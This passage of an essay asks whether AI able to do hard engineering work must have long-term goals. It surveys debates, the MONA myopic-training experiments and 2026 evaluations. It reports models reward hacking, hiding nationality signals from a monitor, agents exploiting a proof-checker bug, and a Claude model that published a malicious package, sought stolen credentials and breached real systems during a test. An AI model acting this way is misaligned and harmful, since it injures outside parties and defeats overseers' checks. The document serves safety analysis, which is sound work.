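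We can't tell from Wentworth's list which of these cases we are in. The list is a count of possible plans, but a trained planner doesn't pick from them at random, just as an image generator doesn't pick at random from all the ways to hide a llama. A planner that learned from engineering documents will start with the sort of plan that engineers write. Wentworth's count matters more the further the planner has to search beyond those.

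Ngo replied in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. His list ran from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, with proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and taking over the USA among the tasks in between. The argument clearly fails for chess, and he was willing to grant it for the galaxy, even though its wording is otherwise the same. He asked what makes curing cancer hard enough for the argument to work. People need to be very goal-directed to do it, he argued, but they are also badly suited to abstract thinking, which is why computers beat them so easily at chess.

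One commenter answered that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the outside world. Another pointed out that even chess is safe only if the plan is limited to moves. Otherwise, a machine searching for the most reliable way to win might suggest asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, to unsettle him with a hint about his affair. Ngo agreed that a more goal-directed machine would do better at any of these tasks. But he denied that a machine must be very goal-directed to do them very well, so he saw no reason to be confident that training for such a task would produce a very goal-directed machine.

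By this standard the rocket is a mixed case. Designing the engine is very hard but involves few people, while negotiating with the steel producer is much easier but consists of dealing with people. The company could ask the planner for the engine and do the negotiating itself, but it would still have to judge an engine that its own staff couldn't have designed. A test stand helps, although it won't reveal a fault that appears only after a year in space, or one that somebody has hidden.

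### Imitating people

A company could also train an AI to imitate a good rocket engineer. Byrnes argues that an AI that founds successful companies or invents new branches of science can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain why it finds the ones that work. He thinks the only plausible explanations in practice are that the AI searches for actions that lead to outcomes it wants, or that it copies what a skilled person would do.

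Byrnes expects a powerful search for outcomes to be ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it, because it changes the goals that people meant to give it. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Imitation doesn't have this problem, since the people it copies mostly aren't ruthless, but he thinks it can't go far beyond human abilities. In his view, language models will never become superintelligent if they keep getting their abilities from human examples, and someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that does. He thinks any method that takes language models far past those examples will have to rely on the search for outcomes.

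To explain what he means by "far", Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Since 30,000 BC, people have invented writing, science and industry without anybody giving them the answers, but he doesn't think language models could do something similar. If they kept their discoveries in notes, they would have to work with entire sciences that their training had never covered. If they updated their own networks instead, some process would have to select which new ideas they learned. Errors would build up if they learned whatever seemed right, so the selection would have to depend on what actually worked. Over the centuries, the original human examples would matter less and less as the models learned more from what worked.

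One reader argued in the comments that since people managed all this, a perfect imitation of people would too, so a model that failed in the sealed world would just be a bad imitation. Byrnes answered that models imitate what a person knows at a given time, but not how the person learns. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand people studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, would know category theory and all the usual beginners' mistakes. He doubts that it could then work out a new field for itself.

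Another reader suggested that a model could think for a long time, write up its best work, and train on that. Byrnes expects the model's mistakes to accumulate as it repeats this process. If each round corrupted 1% of what the model knew and nothing repaired the damage, only about 37% would be left after a hundred rounds. Experiments could repair some of the damage, but then the model would again be learning from what works.

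A third reader suggested training the model's character throughout, so that its decent motives never fade. This reader also observed that people learn a great deal just from being surprised by what they see, which isn't imitation and involves little search for outcomes. This is a gap in Byrnes's argument, because a program can learn to predict the weather from past weather without imitating anyone or seeking a particular outcome. Byrnes accepts that ordinary programming can also do impressive things, but he thinks he would have heard of another promising route to superintelligence if there were one.

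The sealed world also demands much more than a rocket does. The company needs only one new kind of engine, and its engineers can keep supplying test results. Thousands of copies of a good engineer, working day and night, might design it without going very far beyond what good engineers already know. The mathematical results that AI systems were the first to prove in 2026 don't show how far imitation alone can go, because language models now also learn by reinforcement. Byrnes did say it would clearly surprise him if a company trained a model by reinforcement from scratch, with no imitation, and found that it wasn't ruthless.

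If an AI could build the rocket by imitating people, that would probably be one of the safer ways to do it. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. Training an AI to imitate people well therefore pushes it away from taking control and letting everyone die.

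Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that some hidden part of an imitator might take over. One argument is that an imitator must contain a part that can reason from goals to actions, because people do this, and that this part will pursue goals of its own. They reply that this part needs someone to give it a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do, and that it produces only a plan. For example, it could work out which emails an engineer would send to get some computers made without sending any of them.

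Another of the six arguments is that a hidden agent could imitate people faithfully during training so that it can do as it likes afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent's only useful contribution during training would be to approve the imitation every time, which doesn't require an agent. Training would therefore tend to replace the agent with something simpler, or put that part of the network to better use.

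These are strong arguments about pure imitation and human extinction, but smaller risks remain. People commit fraud, for example, so a faithful copy of a person might cheat the steel producer. And nobody has ever had thousands of copies of themselves working around the clock, so we can learn little from history about what people would do with that much power.

### Rewarding each step as people see it

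Reinforcement learning can discover things that no person has done, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to keep this advantage while shortening the AI's goal horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is a form of myopic training, which rewards only near-term results or approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that come after it. If rᵢ is the reward at step i and T is the last step, the action at step i learns from

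rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

Under MONA, it learns only from

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the rocket designer places temperature sensors on a test engine, then runs the engine and is rewarded for cool readings. Ordinary training will teach it to put the sensors in cool places. With MONA, the readings don't affect how it learns to place sensors, so it learns to put them where an engineer thinks they should go.

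In one of DeepMind's experiments, a Gemini language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough, and the first model was rewarded when its program passed them. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorts lists. It earned less reward overall than the ordinary model, but its programs did better on tests the researchers wrote separately.

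Another experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

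The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher, although a monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality. It had learned to signal nationality to itself through its tone. For instance, the data was rigged so that English applicants should be rejected, and the model described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

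The last experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and the game ends when the camera sees this. Since every box earns a point, the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from DeepMind's published data. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the job properly 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time.

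That result depended on a perfect overseer. The researchers had calculated the ideal strategy for the grid and based the approval on it, which nobody can do for a fusion rocket. Heath used small trained models as overseers instead. In the best run the agent still never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything doesn't get the chance to cheat. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have needed more training.

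The approval also has to be independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the loan decisions a fixed model made after reading each rewritten application, the hidden nationality signals came back. This is awkward for an engineering company, which would naturally want to reward designs that worked. Its overseers can presumably learn from an engine that explodes and judge the next design better, but the explosion mustn't change the reward for the design that caused it.

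MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. For example, the programming model could have written a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The steps therefore have to be small enough for an overseer to judge, and the AI still has a reason to make each one look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues also say that their method removes only one incentive. A model could still have picked up harmful goals elsewhere.

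A company that used MONA would mainly lose the chance to discover good strategies that its overseers don't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved it. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought it was enough to watch those systems for cheating and correct it.

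MONA can still produce an agent that outperforms the experts who oversee it. Suppose each step is scored by how well an expert would do if they took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent will then do at least as well as the expert, because it can pick the best next step every time. So a company could get an AI rocket designer that is somewhat better than its best engineers, as long as each step makes sense to them. If the first fusion engine depends on an idea that looks like a mistake, the AI will have to wait until somebody understands why the idea is good. A research team or a prediction market could act as the overseer and might understand sooner, but traders in a market might also notice a trick that raises the score and bet on it without telling anyone.

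### Predicting without acting

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals, not even short-term ones. It would explain the world and answer questions about it, but not act in it. One part of the system would come up with theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, taking into account how likely each theory is to be true.

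Suppose the best theory of the rocket's plasma has a 90% chance of being right, and implies that a new engine can't leak radiation. A rival theory has a 10% chance of being right, and implies a 50% chance of a leak. A system that used only the more probable theory would report no risk. One that weighted both by their probabilities would report a 5% risk, and the company could refuse to run any engine with a risk above 1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using their system to screen other AI agents' actions in this way, and also to help scientists with their research.

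This is much like the weather program that Byrnes's two explanations leave out. A system that learns from experiments could go beyond what people know without copying them or having goals. But it couldn't build a rocket, or even design one, unless somebody gave it designs to assess. If the company asks which of a million designs is most likely to fly, it is using the predictions to search for an outcome, and all the worries about plan writers apply again. And if a program carries out each answer and then queries the system again, the two together are an agent, as with language models.

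Science also needs new experiments. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that designing an experiment is already a kind of planning, because it means searching for a set-up that will have particular consequences. He agreed that an AI that only studied data it hadn't helped produce would be less dangerous than an active scientist. But he couldn't think of anything such an AI could do that would stop other people from building dangerous AI.

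A rocket company doesn't need to do that. Its engineers could choose the experiments themselves and use the system to predict the results, although the work would then go only as fast as they did. In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The original proposal explained the design but didn't include a working system, so it couldn't show whether such a predictor would be as capable as an ordinary language model that cost the same to train.

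In all five methods, people do some of the work that a single rocket-building agent would do itself. Most of the methods conflict with the fourth premise, at least as a claim about the AI.

| Method | What it gives up | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Speed, and designs whose parts depend closely on each other | The fourth, for any single AI: the company checks progress towards the rocket |
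| Writing plans | Acting directly, and using plans that people can't assess | None: it only denies that whatever finds the responses must also carry them out |
| Imitation | Ideas far beyond what people have already done | The second in part, since many obstacles resemble ones people have met, and the fourth, since the AI responds as a person would |
| MONA | Steps whose value no overseer can foresee | The fourth: the AI learns from an overseer's forecast and not from the eventual outcome |
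| Scientist AI | Choosing what to build or test, and doing it | The fourth, for the AI: it checks theories against data, and people check designs against the goal |

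## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies gave language models jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, without waiting to find out which of these methods work. Nobody designed these models to test the argument about long-term goals, but they are the best evidence available, and some people in the debate had made predictions beforehand.

### Theorems

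Ngo and Yudkowsky began their 2021 conversation with mathematics. Ngo thought an AI trained to prove theorems, perhaps on problems set by another system, could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the real world. He pointed to GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could do some reasoning without acting much like an agent.

Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was probably overestimating how separate these abilities are, because people prove theorems with the same reasoning they once used to chip handaxes and deal with each other. But he allowed that formal proof might be an exception, and that a fairly shallow mind with a huge memory and a deep search might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, in a form that a machine could check. He expected science to be harder, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and think up experiments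 to tell them apart.

AI has since become very good at mathematics. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes it as solving extremely hard open problems at a remarkable rate. Any such solution that a program can check step by step is the sort of machine-readable proof Yudkowsky had in mind.

This doesn't settle the disagreement in Ngo's favor, because Yudkowsky had said that his view didn't rule it out. The proofs would refute only the view that mathematics at this level requires goals about the world, and only if we knew that the systems had no such goals. Correct proofs are unusually poor evidence about that, because a program that checks a proof gives the same result whatever goals the proof's author had. This is also why proofs are unusually safe to accept from an AI.

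Ngo had also imagined a system that understood only mathematics, or mathematics and some other sciences. Language models learn from nearly everything people write, so their success doesn't show that mathematical ability develops separately from the ability to deal with people.

### How close the measured abilities come to engineering

METR, an organisation that tests AI, uses a wider range of tasks, largely in software, and rates each one by how long it takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have task horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

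The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tried about how long people take. But a systematic error in those estimates as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI systems have about as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

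Horizons also look shorter in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. It warns that progress on other work may not have sped up in the same way.

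So the proofs and the 27-hour figure mostly concern work that a machine can check. Building a rocket includes a lot of this work, such as writing the control software. But nobody can check an engine design in a second, because somebody has to decide what to test, run the test and interpret the result.

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured something closer to that. The model acted as a researcher on one of eight open-ended problems in AI research. It designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model drew conclusions and designed the next experiment. This cycle repeated until the model had used 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or 120 hours had passed. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard to beat.

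The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, reaching the same score with less than half the computing power. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were so few problems. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores haven't been rising any faster, and seem to be improving only gradually.

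Yudkowsky thought this ability made science more dangerous than formal proof, and AI now has it, at least for experiments on computers. This result is the most relevant to engineering, because a rocket designer also spends much of the time choosing the next test based on the last one. But *TasteVal* has no counterpart to the steel producer, and a failed experiment in it wastes some chip time without destroying the only test stand.

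The result is also consistent with both views. According to the necessity argument, any system that does this well will keep checking its choices against the outcome, as Opus 5.5 evidently did. Critics predict that a system can do so for a problem it is given and then drop the goal. *TasteVal* measured the models' performance but not their goals afterwards.

Models are much worse at choosing which problem to work on. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The best model was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Random guessing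 would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so this isn't a strong result.

Political science shows a similar gap. The newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but Hall and Myers found that they mostly fail to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only the literature available in 2025, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but fell far short on the specific approaches. This is a slightly unfair test of judgement, since a proposal can be good even if nobody published it.

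A company that wants a fusion rocket has already chosen the problem, so this weakness wouldn't rule out an AI rocket designer. But a long project involves many smaller choices about what to work on, and some take years to prove right or wrong. Current systems therefore have much of the ability the argument assumes, though probably not all of it.

### A key that opens nothing

If ability can't settle the question, researchers have to look for goals directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to do this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model could see a whole grid, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The researchers generated 300 grids, from open floors to mazes, and ran ten attempts on each. The model chose the best move less often on larger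 grids and grids with more walls, but rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. It was evidently responding to where the goal was rather than to incidental features of the layout.

In the next experiment, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked its way, and it succeeded every time. Both sides would predict this, since fetching the key is part of a task that someone gave the model.

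Then the researchers removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it nearer to the key, though some would have done so by chance. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of attempts, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key, but with about a hundred pairs of attempts, that is a difference of only a few attempts.

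The model's attraction to the key is a small-scale version of the AI that gathers computing power on every job because it usually helps. If language models had a general habit of collecting useful-looking things, it would be a first step towards a standing goal, and someone who expects such goals could point to the key as an early sign. But the prompt had explained what keys and doors are for, and the model may have taken that as a hint. A critic would expect a small model to make mistakes like this. To tell a general habit from a response to the prompt, researchers would have to look for the same attraction across many kinds of task, including some where the prompt doesn't mention the object.

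The researchers also trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. These plans were clearest before the model wrote out its reasoning. Afterwards, its activity mostly concerned the next move. All of this planning took place within a single grid, so the results can't show whether anything carried over to the next one.

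### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

A system with a goal of its own should go wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask how AI systems fail. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question or task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

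Suppose an autopilot tries to land a rocket on a mark. Half of its landings are 5 metres too far east and half are 1 metre too far east. The average landing is 3 metres off, so the squared bias is 9. Each landing is 2 metres from the average, so the variance is 4. The total error is 13, and the error-incoherence is the variance's share of it, 4/13 or 31%. After an upgrade, half the landings are 2 metres too far east and half are 2 metres too far west. The total error has fallen to 4, but the error-incoherence has risen to 100%, because all the remaining error is variance.

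Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Long attempts were more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

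Hägele and colleagues predict from this that future AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident but is less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently. If they are right, that counts against the strongest version of the necessity argument, in which AI that is better at long tasks also pursues some outcome more steadily, and it fits the view of critics who expect AI to behave incoherently.

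However, the measure leaves out successes. The larger models also made fewer errors, so they more reliably did what they were asked, which is the sort of coherence we would expect if the argument from hard engineering is right. A system can also pursue the same end by different means. A burglar who tries the front door on Monday and a window on Tuesday will look incoherent to anyone who records only which part of the house he touched. Comparing software repairs by which checks they passed could miss a common purpose in the same way. The study is good evidence that the models of 2025 weren't pursuing one hidden goal through every mistake, but weaker evidence about what more capable models will do.

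### Thirty-four hours in the wrong place

Later tests of Claude models unintentionally showed how far an AI will go to complete a task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the models broke into real outside systems during tests. Each model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a secret piece of text. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access. The instructions didn't list which systems were off limits. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

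In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet after about 30 of its 1,881 actions. It had read that someone at the target company would regularly install a certain package of code. Nobody had yet published that package on PyPI, the public library for such packages, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under the same name. It needed an email address to register with PyPI and a phone number to get the email address, but the phone number cost money. It tried to use other people's credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When these attempts failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it. One of those systems leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

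The model's behavior was only a little less strange than that of Soares's blender, which crawls to the pantry for apples. The model kept meeting obstacles that nobody had listed, and after each one it returned to the same target. This is also a clear case of instrumental convergence with a short goal horizon, because the model sought money to get a phone number that it needed for the exercise.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation.

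By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it carry on. Its researchers reran the model from points in the transcript and changed what it saw:

| What the researchers did | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Showed it each piece of evidence separately | Judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, compared with about 1% during the incident |
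| Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the plan | Noted that the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
| Told it outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
| Reminded it which systems were in scope, immediately before it acted | Stopped 90% of the time |
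| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |

These results fit a task goal better than a standing goal. The model stopped when the evidence was unmistakable, and Anthropic found no sign that it had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide its actions. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after it had tried and failed to abort its task, and a system that wanted above all to succeed would be unlikely to try to abort.

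But one run can't reveal much about the goals a model pursues across jobs. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, but a model could have a lasting goal without leaving such signs.

The most worrying result is how quickly the reminders lost their effect. People are supposed to be able to change a goal that comes from a prompt by giving another prompt. Here they could, but the effect had more than halved after three turns of the model's own work. On a job with almost two thousand actions, somebody would have to keep repeating the instruction. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already been following it. That would explain the result without a long-term goal.

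The incident also bears on a guess Ngo made in 2021. He imagined an AI that was trained on experiments lasting hours or days and lost track of what it was doing when it ran for a week or a month. Yudkowsky answered that a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) had turned out to work on 4,000, and that he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold stretch either. Mythos 5 never lost track of its task, and was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out. But it did lose track of whether its actions might affect real systems. When researchers paused the transcript and asked, the share of answers in which it admitted they might rose to about 88% early on, fell almost to zero, and jumped to about 40% after the model had condensed its own notes for the second time.

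Ngo also guessed that an AI could do science with little awareness of being an AI in training, since such awareness would be hard to acquire by accident. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly about whether it was in a simulation. This was hardly an accident, since developers tell their models a good deal about what they are, but it counts in favour of Yudkowsky's view of what people would actually build.

The incident supports both sides of the main question. It fits the necessity argument that a system good at getting around obstacles will also get around the ones that protect people, and it fits Christiano's objection that the target will come from the prompt. It also counts against the hope that a model trained to do a job will do it without acquiring money or stolen credentials, even if it can identify them as useful. But this job was hacking, and a model that has learned to act like a hacker may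 behave better as an engineer.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. So the faulty set-up isn't the whole explanation either.

Later models did better. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did something comparable about 30% of the time. Error-incoherence can mislead here. If we score a harmful run as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the error for Mythos 5 is 0.8, of which 0.64 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 20%. The newer models have an error of 0.3 and an error-incoherence of 70%, so they look much less coherent simply because they do harm less often.

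### Whether these systems are capable enough to count

Someone who accepts the necessity argument can grant all of this and reply that it concerns the wrong systems. Barnett and Gillen were writing about tasks on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and 27 hours is less than one person's working week. If building the first fusion rocket would take a hundred engineers five years, each working 2,000 hours a year, the project is a million hours of work, about 37,000 times as long as a 27-hour task. If task horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach one engineer's year of work in about 22 months and a million hours in about four and a half years. Both estimates assume that the trend applies to work nobody can check quickly, and the million-hour estimate also treats the work of a hundred people as one long job.

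The reply is fair. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR also attributed the low risk from the company's models mainly to their limited abilities. But if today's models are too weak for their good behaviour to count as evidence against the argument, then the cybersecurity incidents can't count as evidence for it either.

Soares's version does predict how systems at intermediate levels will behave, because he thinks ability and wanting increase together. Task horizons grew about 27-fold in the 20 months to November 2026. The models' persistence must have grown too, as Soares would expect, since no system can finish a 27-hour job without it. But recklessness didn't simply increase with ability, since the newer Claude models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, at least in a simulation. None of these studies found clear evidence of a goal that lasts from one task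 to the next, though only the experiment with the useless key came close to testing for one. This is moderate evidence that persistence on a task doesn't bring standing goals with it at the present level of ability, but it is little guide to whether they will appear later.

In 2023 one of Soares's readers tried to agree on a test with him in advance, asking for predictions that would distinguish his theory from others and offering some in return. The reader gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that judges would prefer to a random bookshop novel at least half the time, and, if so, an 85% chance that an AI at least as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Someone else objected that the disagreement was almost entirely about what "tool-like" means, and that measuring it would take substantial scientific progress. The first reader thought a poll of researchers would be enough.

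A more direct test would give one model hundreds of unrelated jobs and occasionally let it do slightly worse on the current job to gain something useful only in later ones, such as wider permissions. A model with only task goals would have no reason to accept, while one with a standing goal often would. The test would work only if the model believed the jobs were real, and Mythos 5 insisted it was in a simulation even when it wasn't.

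## Why plans for AI risk depend on the answer, and on when it is noticed

Companies and governments have to make plans for AI before anyone has a clear result from a test like that. What they should do depends on two questions. Does AI that can do the most valuable work have long-term goals by default? And would an AI with long-term goals usually seek dangerous amounts of power? The possible answers give four cases:

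| | AI with long-term goals would usually seek power | AI with long-term goals usually wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| The most valuable AI has such goals by default | Avoid building it | Learn to work alongside it, and put other dangers first |
| The most valuable AI lacks them by default | Build that AI, try to stop people from building the other kind, and prepare defences in case someone does | Treat AI as a tool, and worry mainly about misuse |

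An AI might have long-term goals by default even if it could do the same work without them. Suppose an AI that designs rockets costs 5% more without long-term goals than with them. Governments could require the safer design, and most companies would probably accept the extra cost, if reluctantly. If it costs five times as much, many companies will look for a way around the rule. If the safer design isn't available at any price, long-term goals are necessary, and avoiding them means going without the rocket.

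### If long-term goals are not necessary

In this case a company could get its rocket from one of the safer designs, and those designs could compete. But people might still build agents with long-term goals. They might also use AI without such goals to do harm, since a system with no aims of its own helps whoever gives it instructions.

People might build the riskier agents because human feedback is slow and expensive, which gives companies a reason to let their systems run for longer without it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents. They accept that high ability doesn't strictly require this, since a system could in theory answer questions better than any person without having goals of its own.

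Approving each of the 1,881 actions in the worst Mythos 5 incident, at one minute per action, would have taken a person 31 hours. A company could check only the risky actions, but then a person or a system has to decide which actions are risky.

Removing the supervisor may also change the system. As agents get fewer corrections, they rely more on their own internal objectives, which Genewein and colleagues think makes harmful side goals more likely. Even a system that only answers questions has an incentive to steer its users towards questions with predictable answers if it aims to minimize its future prediction errors. Scoring each prediction separately would weaken this incentive, since an easier question tomorrow wouldn't improve today's score.

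Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that pays for supervision may lose business to one that doesn't. Countries face a similar problem. Allan Dafoe, one of Genewein's co-authors, has argued that rivalry between states favours those that adopt powerful technologies, whatever the effect on people's welfare, and that states which refuse tend to lose influence or disappear.

A single careless developer might also be enough to cause a disaster, and the number of people who can afford advanced AI is growing. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The estimate doesn't cover training, but someone who steals or downloads a trained model only has to run it.

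Suppose each group able to run a dangerous agent has a 2% chance of doing so in any given year. With five such groups, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With fifty, it is 64%. So persuading the five leading companies to use safer designs would help for a while, but it would help less as costs fall and more groups become able to run a dangerous agent.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand the harm that gets through. They consider AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do. Kapoor and Narayanan set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight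 First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Medicine is Kapoor and colleagues' main example. AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They think most people either dismiss this obstacle or treat it as final. Kapoor and colleagues would rather ask how to make the trials faster, for example by doing more of the testing in computer simulations.

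If they are right about these bottlenecks, companies also have less to gain from autonomous agents. Suppose a rocket takes three years to design and seven to test and license. If an AI under close supervision cuts the design work to one year, the rocket is ready after eight years. An autonomous agent that designs twelve times as fast, in one month, gets the company its rocket only 11 months sooner. That might not be worth the risk, unless a rival is about to win the launch contract. The pressure to use autonomous agents is much greater in software, where a company can often test and sell a product within days.

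Yudkowsky agrees about the bottlenecks but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In a second conversation with Ngo in 2021, he pointed out that people already know how to build cheap houses and design vaccines in a day, but rules hold them back. He therefore expected AI to have little effect on the economy until some system could bypass the rules altogether, by which time it would be too late. Ngo thought regulation was a serious obstacle but nowhere near serious enough to make the change that sudden. The two conclusions apply to different systems, because licensing delays a company that wants permission to launch but not a system that is prepared to launch without it.

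Institutions might also help restrain AI systems that work in groups. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick soon spread. But several other agents pointed out the cheating without being asked, tried to alert the conference organisers, and finally staged a boycott. They had no way to punish the cheats or reach the experimenters, and Paglieri and colleagues think these powers could have contained the cheating. This is encouraging, although agents that act as referees could be persuaded to allow cheating or join in.

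A task goal and a faulty checker were enough for the agents to cheat, so none of them needed a long-term goal. Even in the better case, people would therefore have to deal with such accidents as well as misuse.

### If long-term goals are necessary

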